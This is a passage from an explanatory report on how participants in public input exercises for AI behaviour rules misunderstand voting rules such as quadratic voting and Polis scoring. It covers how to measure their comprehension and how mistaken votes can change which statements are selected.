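Fewer people than expected cast zero votes on a proposal. Quarfoot and colleagues suspect that some respondents used their last credits on issues they had meant to leave alone. Suppose someone casts nine votes on one proposal and four on another, using 81 + 16 = 97 credits. A tenth vote on the first would take 19 more credits and a fifth on the second would take 9, so she can use her last three credits only for single votes on proposals she doesn't care about. If she believes she should use the whole budget, she will cast those votes and the organisers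 will record three opinions she doesn't hold.

Other voters have credits left over that they want to use but can't. In *The User Experience Problems Of Quadratic Voting*, Daub describes building an app for a 2022 vote at a German exhibition hall, where each person had 25 credits for three proposals. A voter who cast three votes on each of two proposals had 7 credits left. Two votes on the third cost 4 credits and three cost 9, so at least 3 credits went unused. Daub often saw that this confused users, and found it hard to teach people the difference between credits and votes. These are one developer's impressions, but the arithmetic applies to any version that allows only whole votes. It might explain some of the unspent tokens in the Inclusive.AI trials, if that platform also allowed only whole votes.

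Misunderstanding the price in quadratic voting could matter because the method's usefulness seems to depend on it. *I can show what I really like* (2021) compares quadratic voting with rating scales and presents it as a promising alternative. In later preliminary results, the Crowd Dynamics Lab (2022) found that neither a fixed budget with an ordinary price of one credit per vote nor quadratic prices without a fixed budget differed significantly from a rating scale in how well they drew out people's preferences. Participants who overlook that the price rises with the square of the number of votes may therefore lose much of the benefit. This is an inference, because the experiments did not deliberately make anyone misread the price. The lab notes that a rating scale is easy to understand, while a quadratic survey requires people to learn a new interface.

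Some experiments admit only people who understand the voting rule. A planned experiment in the AEA RCT Registry, a public list of economics trials, gives participants unlimited attempts at a quiz on quadratic voting. Those who pass receive a dollar, and those who give up receive 50 cents. Only those who pass can go on to the group sessions. This is a sensible way to study how people behave when they know the rule, but the voting results will describe a more select group than an AI exercise invites. The number of people who give up could be more useful to an organiser than the voting results.

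People who pass such a quiz may still not vote as the theory predicts. The theory assumes that they buy votes in proportion to what they would gain by changing the result. Kaplow and Kominers (2016), in *Who Will Vote Quadratically?*, doubt that voters in large electorates will do this, because each voter has only a tiny chance of changing the result. Voters may instead buy votes to express themselves or because they overestimate their influence. An odd-looking allocation is therefore weak evidence that someone misunderstood the price of votes.

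### Dividing a city's budget

In participatory budgeting, residents vote on how to spend public money, and cities have tried many kinds of ballot. Fairstein, Benadè and Gal (2023), in *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World*, recruited about 1,800 people online for elections in an imaginary city with 10 or 20 projects taken from real ones. Each person had to pass a simple quiz about the task before voting with one of six kinds of ballot.

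Afterwards the researchers asked people simple questions about the vote they had just cast, and paid a 75 percent bonus to those who answered consistently. In an average group of about 75 people, 58 passed, so nearly a quarter failed despite the bonus and having passed the quiz minutes earlier. Fairstein and colleagues point out that a person may fail because of confusion, boredom or random clicking. The failure rate is therefore best read as an upper limit on how many of these people were confused enough to forget or contradict their own vote. It does not measure whether they knew how the city would add up the votes.

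The differences between ballots are more informative, because they show how badly ease ratings can mislead:

| Ballot | How easy people found it | How consistent they were |
|---|---|---|
| Approve up to a set number of projects | Easiest | Above average, behind the rankings |
| Divide 100 points among projects | Quite easy | Lowest of the six |
| Rank projects by value for money | Hardest by a clear margin | Among the highest |

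People who divided points reported little difficulty but were the worst at recalling their votes. People who ranked by value for money disliked the method and took the longest, but they remembered their votes well, perhaps because the effort made them think.

Participants also felt that approving a few projects captured their preferences best. This can't be literally true, since a points ballot records which projects a person likes most and by how much. They may have mistaken being comfortable with the ballot for being heard, or had nothing to compare it with, since each person saw only one ballot.

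In *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (2023), each participant tried six ballots. Participants found it easiest to select any number of projects (3.25 on a five-point scale) and hardest to distribute five points (1.71). But they felt best able to express themselves on ballots with a ranking or ten points to distribute. They complained that some ballots gave them too few points to show what they meant, and that others gave them so much freedom that they felt overwhelmed.

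*Fair and Inclusive Participatory Budgeting* (Wellings, Banaie Heravan and colleagues, 2023) invited 90 Swiss students to compare ranking with cumulative voting, in which people divide a fixed number of tokens and each token counts as one vote. The 27 who responded gave cumulative voting 7.63 out of 10 for letting them express their preferences, against 6.06 for ranking. The paper calls this difference significant at a p-value of 0.15, but the usual threshold is 0.05. It also suggests that the findings extend to quadratic voting, which no student tried. In quadratic voting, the number of tokens needed is the square of the number of votes cast. People are most likely to get this rule wrong, and the study didn't test it because cumulative voting doesn't use it.

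In an earlier experiment, reported in *Efficiency and Usability of Participatory Budgeting Methods*, Benadè, Itzhak and colleagues asked people to choose survival gear for a desert island under a weight limit. Fairstein and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote that paper, later criticised the experiment because one set of items might be obviously best. People could then give much the same answer on every ballot without understanding any of them.

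### When a mistake looks like a preference

Researchers have mostly looked for votes that seem wrong. But Cason and Plott (2014), in *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition*, showed that a mistaken answer can look reasonable to someone who doesn't know what the participant wanted.

The experimenters gave each participant a card that they would buy back for two dollars. The participant wrote down an offer, the lowest price at which she would sell, and then uncovered a randomly drawn price. If this price was at least as high as her offer, she received the price rather than her offer. Otherwise, she received two dollars. The best offer is therefore two dollars. Someone who offers three dollars gains nothing if the price is four dollars, since she would have received four anyway, and she loses 50 cents if the price is $2.50, since she receives only two dollars.

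Only about one person in six wrote an offer within five cents of two dollars on the first try. Many of the others bid as if they would receive the amount they had written, which was not the rule. If it had been, asking for more than two dollars would have made sense. For instance, the best offer would have been four dollars if every price from zero to six dollars were equally likely.

Cason and Plott could see the mistake because they had set the value of the card. Economists use the same procedure to find out what people think a mug or a lottery ticket is worth, and there they would take a four-dollar offer as a four-dollar valuation. They might then build a theory about why owners value their possessions so highly. Cason and Plott warned that mistakes can look like unusual preferences. But in *Game Form Misconceptions Are Not Necessary for a Willingness-to-Pay vs. Willingness-to-Accept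 Gap*, Bartling, Engl and Weber (2015) argued that owners can ask for more than buyers will pay even when everyone understands the procedure.

Organisers of AI exercises face the same problem as the economist with the mug. A participant in quadratic voting who treats credits as votes will appear to have milder preferences than she really has. If many people make this mistake, the organisers may report that the public has no strong feelings about how a chatbot should behave, and they won't be able to detect the error from the votes alone.

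### People who misreport when honesty is best

Under some systems for assigning applicants to places, applicants do best by ranking their choices honestly. In the match that assigns American medical graduates to hospitals, a computer first tries to place each applicant in her top choice. Each hospital provisionally keeps the applicants it ranks highest and rejects the rest, who then move to the next hospital on their lists. A hospital can drop someone it has kept if an applicant it ranks higher comes along later. An applicant whose first choice rejects her therefore has the same chance at her second choice as if she had listed it first. She gains nothing by listing a safe hospital first, and she may miss a place at the one she wanted.

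Many applicants misreport anyway. Rees-Jones (2018), in *Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, surveyed 579 medical students, and 17 percent said their list had not reflected their true preferences. Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018) gave 1,714 medical students a similar matching task for money, immediately after they had taken part in the real match. The researchers assigned each student's preferences so that they could see who misreported them, and 23 percent did.

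In *The Limits of Incentives in Economic Matching Procedures*, Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer (2021) detected misreporting in real applications to graduate psychology programmes in Israel. Applicants could list the same programme twice, with and without a scholarship. The scholarship had no conditions, yet roughly a fifth of the applicants who faced this choice ranked the unfunded place higher or left the funded one off their list. This figure counts only one conspicuous kind of misreporting, so the true rate was probably higher.

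These results have several possible explanations besides misunderstanding. An applicant may know the rule but not trust the organisers to follow it, or she may be following bad advice from a teacher. A weak applicant may leave out the scholarship because she is sure she won't get it, so omitting it makes almost no difference to her. Hassidim and colleagues found more misreporting among weaker applicants. An applicant may also want to avoid the disappointment of missing her first choice. In the survey of medical students, some of those who said their list was not their own preference may have been accommodating a partner. These explanations fit the laboratory task less well, since it involved no partners and little to be disappointed about, but distrust and bad advice could have carried over from the real match.

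The belief behind many of these lists resembles the Portland voters' fear that ranking more candidates dilutes a vote. In both cases, people assume that one entry will weaken another.

### What carries over to AI exercises

The medical students misreported even though they had far more at stake than anyone who spends 20 minutes rating chatbot replies, so high stakes don't guarantee that people understand the rules. But they do give people a reason to look for an advantage. A participant who will be paid the same whatever the chatbot does has little reason to game the vote or study the rules. The rates of 17 and 23 percent are therefore a poor forecast for AI exercises, where we should expect fewer failed attempts to game the vote and more participants who simply don't know the rules.

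Whether misunderstanding a voting rule does harm depends on what people do when they aren't thinking about the rule. The best guide to this is the first election in each series run by Van der Straeten and colleagues, because participants in an AI exercise usually vote once and never see how their answers affected the score. In those first elections, most students supported the candidate they liked best. On Polis, the equivalent habit is to press the button that matches one's opinion, which is what the organisers want. Quadratic voting has no such safe habit, because people who spend credits in proportion to how much they care understate their strong preferences.

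Familiarity with other elections and surveys can make misunderstandings worse. The people who thought they had three votes were applying a rule that had worked for them in other elections. The pass button on Polis can lead to a similar mistake, since skipping a question in an ordinary survey usually doesn't affect the result.

Organisers may worry less about the number of options, within limits. Fairstein and colleagues found almost no difference in consistency between elections with 10 projects and those with 20. The 2023 exercise had far more options, with 275 statements, but participants saw them one at a time and didn't have to compare them all. Longer lists matter more when each answer affects the others, as when each participant divides one budget of credits among all the options.

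Much of the laboratory evidence comes from students, and several experiments excluded anyone who failed a quiz, so a cross-section of the public would probably make more mistakes with the same rule. Experiments with paid online workers may instead overstate misunderstanding, if workers click carelessly through a rule they could have understood.

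## How to measure whether participants understand the rule

Experimenters can spot a mistaken vote when they have assigned each person's preferences. The organiser of an AI exercise doesn't know what participants want, so she has to ask them about the rule. A workable procedure is:

1. In a pilot, ask about 20 people to explain the rule in their own words, and note their mistakes.
2. Write four or five questions that offer those mistakes as wrong answers, and try them on new people.
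3. In the exercise itself, give a randomly chosen half of the participants a full explanation before they vote.
4. After the vote, ask everyone how well they understood the rule, and then ask the questions.
5. Correct the results for guessing, and report them for each question and each group.
6. Compare the votes of the two halves.

### Four ways of asking

| Instrument | Example | What it misses |
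|---|---|---|
| Self-report | "I understood how the organisers will combine the votes" | False beliefs that people hold confidently |
| Comprehension check | "What does a pass do to a statement's score?" | False beliefs that the organiser didn't think of |
| Predicting the winner | "Here are 15 people's votes on two statements. Which scores higher?" | Right predictions made for the wrong reason |
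| Explaining the rule | "Tell a friend how the votes become a list of rules" | Knowledge that people can't put into words |

Asking participants whether they understand takes seconds, but their answers can greatly overstate their understanding. In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (Ma, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026), 293 parents read the privacy policy of a children's app and took a quiz on it. Only 70 (24 percent) passed on the first try by getting at least five of the six questions right, yet 85 percent later agreed that they understood the terms. Some had seen the correct answers by then, which could explain part of the gap. But a gap remained in the three of six groups where parents who failed had to review the material and try again without seeing the answers. In those groups, 44 percent eventually passed, while about 87 percent said they understood.

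Other studies have compared each person's self-rating with their score. *Understanding Informed Consent* (Tănase, Cosoroabă et al., 2026) tested 275 Romanian adults who had read about a medical procedure and found a correlation of 0.35, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (Saha, Schumann et al., 2020) asked people about rules for hiring men and women fairly. It found a correlation of 0.39 in the first survey but no relationship in the second, larger survey.

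An organiser can't correct self-reports by subtracting a standard amount, because people misjudge their understanding by different amounts and in different directions. In *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025), a study of explainer videos, the people who knew least overrated themselves the most, while those who knew most slightly underrated themselves. Chance exaggerates this pattern, because people who score low through bad luck look overconfident. In *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction* (2026), a study of only ten people, most understood more than they thought.

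*An integrated conceptual framework for evaluating and improving 'understanding' in informed consent* points out that self-reports are still useful for finding text that readers struggle with. They work best when the organiser asks separately about what the buttons do and how responses are counted.

A comprehension check measures the share of participants who understand the rule, but only on the points its questions cover. In the parents' quiz, 78 percent got the easiest question right on the first try, and 32 percent got the hardest right. Questions that work for one rule may also fail for another. Saha and colleagues' nine questions formed a consistent test of the single rule in their first survey. In the second survey, which covered four rules, they dropped between one and five questions per rule because people's answers to those questions correlated only weakly with their results on the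 rest.

Some people also answer based on how they think a rule should work. In the first survey, 57 of 146 people said they had relied at least partly on their own ideas of a correct decision, and they scored much lower than the others. Starting questions with "In this exercise" may reduce this problem.

Prediction tasks avoid technical language. In *Experimental Assessment of Aggregation Principles in Argumentation-enabled Collective Intelligence* (2017), Awad, Bonnefon and colleagues studied which ways of combining opinions people prefer. They judged the rules too hard to explain to people without training in logic, so they showed participants sets of votes with possible outcomes instead. They acknowledged that a few examples can't represent a whole rule.

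Waterschoot, Yera Toledo and colleagues (2025), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?*, tried three kinds of task with 271 people, who saw how five friends had rated ten restaurants and which one an aggregation rule chose for the group. Among people who received no explanation of the rule, the results were:

| Task | Correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the group's restaurant | 73% | 52 seconds |
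| Say whether a given recommendation is correct | 82% | 37 seconds |
| Choose a change that would alter the recommendation | 52% | 113 seconds |

The hardest task comes closest to testing whether people know what their own answer can change. An organiser who used only the easier tasks would probably overestimate how many people understand this.

Asking people to explain the rule can reveal beliefs that nobody anticipated, but somebody has to read and classify the answers. Saha and colleagues had two or three researchers do this in their second survey. People who explained their rule correctly averaged 83 percent on the other questions, so a correct explanation is strong evidence of understanding. An incorrect explanation is only weak evidence of misunderstanding, because people who gave one averaged 52 percent, almost the same as the overall average of 53.

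People may also describe their own behaviour inaccurately. In *Modeling Peoples Voting Behavior with Poll Information* (2019), participants explained how they had decided to vote, but a different strategy often predicted their votes better. Organisers also shouldn't compare rates of understanding measured in different formats. *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process*, a review of 54 interventions tested in randomised trials, notes that scores were markedly lower in a trial that used interviews than in those that used paper tests. Explanations are most useful in the pilot, as a source of realistic wrong answers.

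### Questions for a Polis exercise

These questions fit an exercise that works like the one in 2023. Participants should see the answers in random order.

| Question | Right answer | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Group A has 10 voters and group B has 5. Ten people in A and two in B agree with statement X. Seven in A and four in B agree with statement Y. Which scores higher? | Y | X; they score the same; it depends on how many of the others passed |
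| If you press "Pass / Unsure", what happens to the statement's score? | It falls as much as if you had pressed "Disagree" | Nothing; it falls half as much; it rises |
| Sixty percent of all voters agree with a statement. Does this guarantee it a place in the final rules? | No, because agreement within each opinion group matters | Yes, a majority is enough; yes, if at least 100 people voted; no, because everyone must agree |
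| You submit a statement that means the same as an existing one. How much weight does this add to the idea in the final rules? | None, because the organisers remove or merge duplicates | It doubles the weight; it adds your vote to the existing statement; it adds weight only if you are in a different opinion group |
| Who edits the text of the final rules? | The organisers | Nobody; the people who wrote the statements; all participants, in a second vote |

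The prediction question comes first because a later answer reveals that opinion groups matter. X has 12 supporters out of 15 and Y has 11, so anyone who assumes majority rule will choose X. With Polis's smoothing, X scores 11/12 × 3/7 = 0.39 and Y scores higher, at 8/12 × 5/7 = 0.48.

The answer about passing is correct because Polis includes passes when it counts the votes on a statement, but it holds only if the new vote doesn't change the opinion groups.

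In 2023, 60 percent overall agreement would have ruled a statement out. The score multiplies the groups' shares of agreement, so it can't exceed the lowest share, which can't exceed overall agreement. The statement could score at most about 0.60, below the effective cut-off of 0.723. Participants couldn't have known this, because the cut-off emerged only after the vote, so it is fairer to ask them whether 60 percent guarantees a place.

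The question about duplicates is worded in terms of weight because "Does it help?" has no clear answer. Huang and colleagues merged "AI should be easily understandable" with a statement asking for clear and concise answers, so having two statements gave the idea no extra weight. But a reworded duplicate that the moderators miss collects its own votes, and it might qualify when the original doesn't.

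The question about editing tests whether participants understand how the rules will be used, so organisers should report it separately from the others. A wrong answer may be the organisers' fault. Participants in 2023 read that the researchers would use the rules "to directly instruct our AI chatbot's behavior", and the instructions didn't mention rewording. A careful reader could have concluded that nobody would edit the rules.

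### Correcting for guesses

Some people who don't know the answer will pick it by luck. If a share k of participants know the answer to a four-option question and the rest guess evenly, the share who get it right is k + (1 − k)/4. Solving for k gives:

share who know = (share correct − 0.25) ÷ 0.75

If 70 percent answer correctly, the estimate is (0.70 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 = 60 percent. Of 1,000 participants, 600 would know the answer, and 100 of the other 400 would guess correctly.

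With 1,000 people, the 95 percent margin of error on the raw share is 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 1,000), or about 2.8 points. The correction divides by 0.75, which widens the margin to 3.8 points. If the question also has a "Don't know" button, the organiser can subtract a third of the wrong answers from the right ones. With 65 percent right, 15 percent wrong and 20 percent "Don't know", the estimate is again 60 percent.

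The correction assumes that people who don't know the answer guess evenly among the options, but many will have a definite false belief instead. If everyone who misunderstood the pass button chose "Nothing", nobody would have guessed correctly, and the full 70 percent would know the answer. If people who didn't know the answer ruled out two implausible options and guessed evenly between the other two, the estimate would fall to (0.70 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 40 percent.

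The distribution of wrong answers helps show whether participants guessed or share a false belief. If 30 percent of participants answer wrongly and split evenly among three wrong options, guessing is plausible. If 26 percent of all participants choose the same wrong option, they probably share a false belief, and the organiser learns what to explain better. Organisers should therefore publish the count for every option.

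The correction also changes how the restaurant tasks compare. People had only two options when they judged whether a recommendation was correct, so their 82 percent becomes 64 percent. The other tasks had at least four options. If they had exactly four, the 73 percent for predicting the restaurant also becomes 64 percent, and the 52 percent for the hardest task becomes 36 percent.

### When to test, and whom to count

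Asking comprehension questions after the vote keeps the questions from influencing it. For this reason, *Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026), a study of explanations for recommendations, recorded people's decisions before testing their comprehension. On Polis, a participant who reads a question suggesting that a pass might lower a statement's score could stop passing, even if nobody tells her the right answer.

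This risk may be small in some settings. In *Do control questions influence behavior in experiments?*, Roux and Thöni (2014) tested it in a market game and found that questions asked beforehand didn't affect people's choices. But a question about passing bears directly on which button to press, so it still seems safer to ask it afterwards.

A test after the vote has drawbacks too. Participants may have forgotten the explanation or worked out more of the rule while voting, and those who left early won't take the test. If the explanation stays on the screen during the vote, it should stay there during the test, or the test will partly measure memory.

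Testing participants before and after the elicitation would show what they learned during it. *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (2025) points out that this requires two equally difficult sets of questions. An organiser could write two sets and randomly vary which one comes first, so that any difference in difficulty averages out. Only a random portion of participants should take the early test, so that the organiser can check whether taking it changed their votes.

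The self-report should come before the questions, because a hard test can lower people's confidence. Waterschoot and colleagues asked for self-ratings before and after their six tasks, and the ratings fell.

Only participants' first attempts at comprehension questions should be used to measure understanding. *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants* (2024), a study of a matching procedure like the one for medical graduates, tested people after they had finished the real rounds and paid them for questions they got right on the first attempt. In *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance* (2025), nobody could vote until they had answered every question correctly. Under such a rule, voters' final answers are always right, so they can't be used to measure how many people were confused at first.

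Longer procedures also burden people. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, 17 percent of parents who read a plain policy and took one quiz found the process a burden, compared with 44 percent of those who had to page through the policy in timed sections and retake the quiz if they failed. Organisers should record how many people leave at the test page, since those who stay may understand the rule better than those who leave.

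#### Inattentive participants

An attention check is a question that anyone who reads it can answer, such as "Choose the second option below." Waterschoot and colleagues removed 19 of 290 people for failing such checks, and Tănase and colleagues removed 22 of 305, about 7 percent each. A check on the test page shows only whether people read the test, so another should appear during the vote, with its answers kept out of the Polis data.

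Excluding inattentive participants changes the estimate a little. Suppose 70 of the 1,000 participants fail the attention check and all of them are guessing. The 600 who know the answer are 60 percent of all participants but 65 percent of the 930 attentive ones. Organisers should report both figures, because the votes of inattentive participants may still be part of the result.

People who dislike the rule often understand it well, so they don't need to be separated in this way. In Saha and colleagues' first survey, people who disagreed with the hiring rule averaged 7.0 out of 9 on the comprehension questions, compared with 5.5 for those who agreed with it.

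#### Results by group

A high overall rate of correct answers can hide a low rate in a small group. If 72 percent of 900 people in one opinion group answer correctly and 52 percent of 100 people in the other do, the overall rate is 70 percent. After the correction for guessing, 63 percent of the large group know the answer, but only 36 percent of the small group do. This gap matters on Polis because a single vote counts for more in a small group. The margin of error for the small group is about 13 points after the correction, so an organiser may need to recruit extra people from groups she expects to be small.

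Misunderstanding can affect how people vote, and opinion groups are based on those votes, so organisers should also report results by characteristics they know beforehand, such as age and education. Saha and colleagues found that people with a bachelor's degree scored 14 percentage points higher than those who hadn't finished high school, after accounting for which rule people saw. Tănase and colleagues found no significant difference by education, so organisers can't assume that the least educated participants need the most help.

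### Giving half the participants an explanation

A comprehension check can't show whether misunderstanding changed anybody's vote. Comparing the votes of people who passed and people who failed doesn't show this either, because the two groups may also differ in education, age and opinions. Random assignment avoids this problem.

The software randomly assigns half of the participants to read a full explanation of how the organisers score, merge and edit statements. The other half read the usual instructions and an equally long text about something else, such as the history of the project, so that both groups are equally tired when they start. Everyone takes the same comprehension check after voting.

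All participants should vote on the same set of statements, in random order. In 2023 each statement received about 140 votes on average, so splitting the participants in half would have left about 70 votes per statement in each half. If 80 percent of each half agreed with a statement, the margin of error on the difference between the halves would be about 13 points. If 500 people in each half voted on the same 30 statements, it would be about 5 points. A shared set also stops Polis from showing the two halves different statements.

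The organiser should choose the main comparison in advance because, even if the explanation had no effect, about 14 of 275 statements would show a significant difference by chance at the usual 5 percent level. A natural choice is the share of statements on which each person passes, since this is where knowing the rule is most likely to change a vote.

Suppose people pass on 9 percent of statements with the explanation and 12 percent without it, a difference of 3 points. In the check, 75 percent of people given the explanation know what a pass does, compared with 45 percent of the others, so the explanation taught about 30 people in 100. If it confused nobody who would otherwise have known, and affected votes only by teaching people what a pass does, then the pass rate among the people it taught fell by 3 ÷ 0.30 = 10 points on average.

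The estimate is less certain than the difference it comes from. If people's pass rates have a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin on the 3-point difference is about 1.9 points, and dividing by 0.30 gives the estimate a margin of more than 6 points. If the explanation barely improves scores on the check, we can learn little about misunderstanding by comparing votes. That could easily happen, since the explanations in the restaurant experiment had no significant effect on understanding.

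A change in votes isn't always an improvement. Someone who learns that a pass lowers the score may press "Agree" on a statement she has no opinion about, or start voting strategically. Asking some people in each half why they passed, or why they avoided passing, would help tell these cases apart.

The organiser can also calculate the final list of rules separately for each half, using the same opinion groups for both. The two lists will probably differ a little even if the explanation did nothing, because different people voted. To estimate how much they would differ by chance, she can randomly split all the participants in half 1,000 times and compare the two lists each time. If the real lists differ more than 95 percent of the random pairs do, the explanation probably changed the result.

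## How misunderstanding changes the result

A false belief about the rule changes the result only if it changes how or whether somebody votes, and the changed votes alter what the organisers select. Many false beliefs don't change the result. Suppose 40 percent of an opinion group wrongly think that a pass doesn't affect a statement's score, and a quarter of them therefore pass on statements they mildly like. A tenth of the group then votes differently, but some statements are popular enough to qualify without that tenth's support.

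A participant who wrongly believes that the majority wins does no harm if she still votes according to her view. But another participant with the same belief might oppose a popular statement, decide that a vote against the majority is wasted, and leave without voting. Polis then counts one fewer dissenter, and the statement's score goes up.

### What a tenth of one group can do

Some mistakes do much more damage than others. Take again a statement with 90 percent support in one opinion group and 85 percent in another. If nobody passes, it scores 0.765, above the 2023 cut-off of 0.723. Now suppose the first group votes correctly and a tenth of the second group does one of the following:

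| What a tenth of the second group does | Recorded agreement in that group | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Votes correctly | 85% | 0.765 |
| Reverses "Agree" and "Disagree" | 78% | 0.702 |
| Passes to mean a mild yes | 76.5% | 0.689 |
| Votes on importance, and finds the statement trivial | 76.5% | 0.689 |
| Votes on importance, and finds the statement important | 86.5% | 0.779 |
| Opposes the statement but leaves without voting | 94.4% | 0.850 |

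In the second row, the nine-tenths who vote correctly contribute 76.5 points of agreement. The other tenth contributes 1.5 points, from people who oppose the statement and press "Agree" by mistake. In general, reversed votes lower a group's agreement by this amount:

drop = share of voters who reverse × (share who agree − share who disagree)

Here that is 10% × (85 − 15), or 7 points.

Passing to mean a mild yes lowers measured agreement more than reversing the buttons does. People who reverse their votes remove agreement when they support a statement but add a little back when they oppose one, while people who pass whenever they agree only remove it.

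When some participants vote on importance instead of agreement, statements that people like equally can get different scores. With its real support unchanged, the same statement scores 0.779 if those voters think it important and 0.689 if they think it trivial. A statement about a friendly tone could therefore lose its place on the final list to an equally popular one about weapons. An organiser might prefer that list, but she asked people whether they agreed and would report the list as their answer to that question.

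The last row matters most for statements that ought to fail. Suppose 95 percent of the larger group support a statement, but only 26 of the 40 voters in the smaller group do. The statement scores 0.95 × 0.65 = 0.618 and misses the cut-off. Now suppose half of the 14 opponents leave because they think the majority has already decided and don't know that their votes together would block the statement. Agreement in the smaller group rises to 26 out of 33, and the statement qualifies with 0.748.

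No AI exercise has measured how many votes participants get wrong, so the 10 percent in these examples is an illustration. There is some evidence on passing, from the 119 Polis conversations that Gelauff analysed. The median participant passed on 9.5 percent of votes, at least a quarter never passed, and a tenth passed on 47 percent or more. Many of these passes must come from people with no opinion. But with habits this different, one opinion group could easily pass more than another for reasons unrelated to the statements.

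Passes, especially early ones, can also stop other people from seeing a statement. Under the formula Gelauff gives for choosing which statement to show, a statement that gets three passes from its first three voters is about one-eightieth as likely to appear next as a statement with no votes. If those three voters agree instead, it is about three times as likely to appear. Both figures assume that the statements separate people on the map equally well and that the software works as designed. Three early voters who pass to mean "fine by me" can therefore stop a statement they like from reaching other people.

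The further a statement scores above the cut-off, the more mistaken votes it can receive and still pass. A statement with 95 percent support in both groups scores 0.90, and it would stay above 0.723 even if a fifth of the second group reversed their votes. The statement in the table would still pass if 6 percent of that group reversed their votes, but not if 7 percent did.

### Why the order matters more than the cut-off

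Huang and colleagues set the 2023 cut-off at the score that gave them 95 ideas. If mistakes had lowered every score by the same proportion, the cut-off would have fallen too, and the same statements would have qualified. When the number of places is fixed, mistakes matter only if they change how the statements rank.

Suppose one place is left. Statement X has the support of 95 percent of the first group and 80 percent of the second. Statement Y has the support of 82 percent of the first group and 94 percent of the second.

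| Who reverses their votes | Score of X | Score of Y | Which gets the place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.760 | 0.771 | Y |
| 10% of the second group | 0.703 | 0.699 | X |
| 10% of the first group | 0.688 | 0.711 | Y |
| 10% of both groups | 0.636 | 0.644 | Y |

When only the second group makes mistakes, the place goes to X, the first group's favourite. Reversed votes lower agreement most for the statements a group likes best. In the second group, agreement with Y falls by 8.8 points, from 94 to 85.2 percent, while agreement with X falls by 6 points. A confused group therefore reduces support for its own favourites, and the list shifts toward the preferences of the group that understood the buttons. The third row shows the same effect in the other direction, with Y's lead growing from 0.011 to 0.023.

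Equal error in both groups rarely changes the order. If p and q are the real shares of agreement and a share e of each group reverses its votes, the score becomes:

(1 − 2e)² × pq + e(1 − 2e) × (p + q) + e²

The first term ranks statements by their true score. The second slightly favors statements with a higher total of p and q. Among statements with the same true score, these are the ones that one group likes much more than the other does. The second term can change the order only when two statements are almost tied. For instance, a statement with 98 and 78 percent support has a true score of 0.764, just behind the 0.766 of a statement with 88 and 87 percent. When a tenth of each group reverses, both score 0.640 after rounding, but the first is ahead by about 0.00003.

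Mistakes can be equally common in both groups and still push the result in one direction if they affect only some kinds of statement. Suppose a tenth of participants overlook the word "not". A statement of the form "The AI should not do X" that has 90 percent support in both groups should score 0.81, but its measured support falls to 82 percent in each group, which lowers its score to 0.82 × 0.82 = 0.67. A positively worded statement with 86 percent support in both groups still scores 0.74 and now ranks higher. The final rules would then contain more about what the AI should do and less about what it should avoid than participants wanted.

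Chance affects any one statement's score about as much as reversed votes do. If 40 of a statement's roughly 140 votes came from the smaller group and 80 percent of them agreed, chance variation in which 40 people saw the statement would typically move the score of X by about 0.06 in either direction. If a tenth of the group reversed their votes, the score would move by 0.057. But chance raises some scores and lowers others, while reversed votes lower the scores of all the statements the group favours. Adding participants would reduce the effect of chance but not the effect of reversed votes.

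Wrong answers can also be harder to deal with than missing ones. Lindeboom, Grossi and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots*, studied a different way to choose statements, which tries to give as many participants as possible at least one statement they agree with. When participants answer accurately but see only some of the statements, the number of answers needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of statements. When a small share of answers are wrong, it grows roughly in proportion to the number of statements times the number of participants. In the 2023 exercise that product was about 275,000, and participants cast 38,252 votes. Because the results only give growth rates, they don't show that 38,252 votes were too few, and in tests on real Polis data the methods did considerably better than the worst case. The results also assume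 that errors are random.

### When mistakes change the opinion groups

All these examples keep the opinion groups fixed and leave out Polis's smoothing. They also assume that nobody passes except by mistake. Reversal lowers agreement slightly more when some people pass honestly. If 85 percent of a group agree, 5 percent disagree and 10 percent pass, agreement falls by 8 points when a tenth of the voters reverse their votes, compared with 7 when the other 15 percent all disagree.

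Assuming that the groups stay fixed is a bigger assumption, because Polis forms them from the same votes. A participant who makes mistakes on some statements can end up in the wrong group, which changes the scores of statements they voted on correctly. Suppose 95 of 100 voters in one group and 24 of 40 in the other agree with a statement, giving it a score of 0.57. Ten members of the smaller group then make mistakes on other statements, and Polis moves them to the larger group. Their votes on this statement don't change, but its score falls to 0.45 if all ten agree with it and rises to 0.69 if all ten disagree.

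Polis fills in most of each person's votes with other people's averages, so a few mistakes may be enough to move someone on the map. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) adds that the method for drawing the map is not designed for yes-or-no data, and that the grouping step can put people in a group whose centre is far from their position. The groups are somewhat unstable even without mistakes. Gelauff's recalculation changed the number of groups in 42 conversations and raised it in 33 of them. Each extra group adds another factor to the score, and often a smaller set of people whose mistakes can lower it.

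In an extreme case, confused participants could form their own group. Suppose a tenth of participants mix up the buttons and reverse every vote. If people agree about most statements, as they did in 2023, the reversers will seem to disagree with everyone else about nearly everything, and Polis could well put them in a separate group. A statement that a share p of people really support would then score p × (1 − p), so the most divisive statements would rank highest. A statement with 90 percent support would score 0.09, while one that splits people evenly would score 0.25. This can't have happened in 2023, because no score could have exceeded 0.25 and the median was 0.70. The possibility is still a reason to look closely at any small group that rejects everything.

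### Credits, ratings and comparisons

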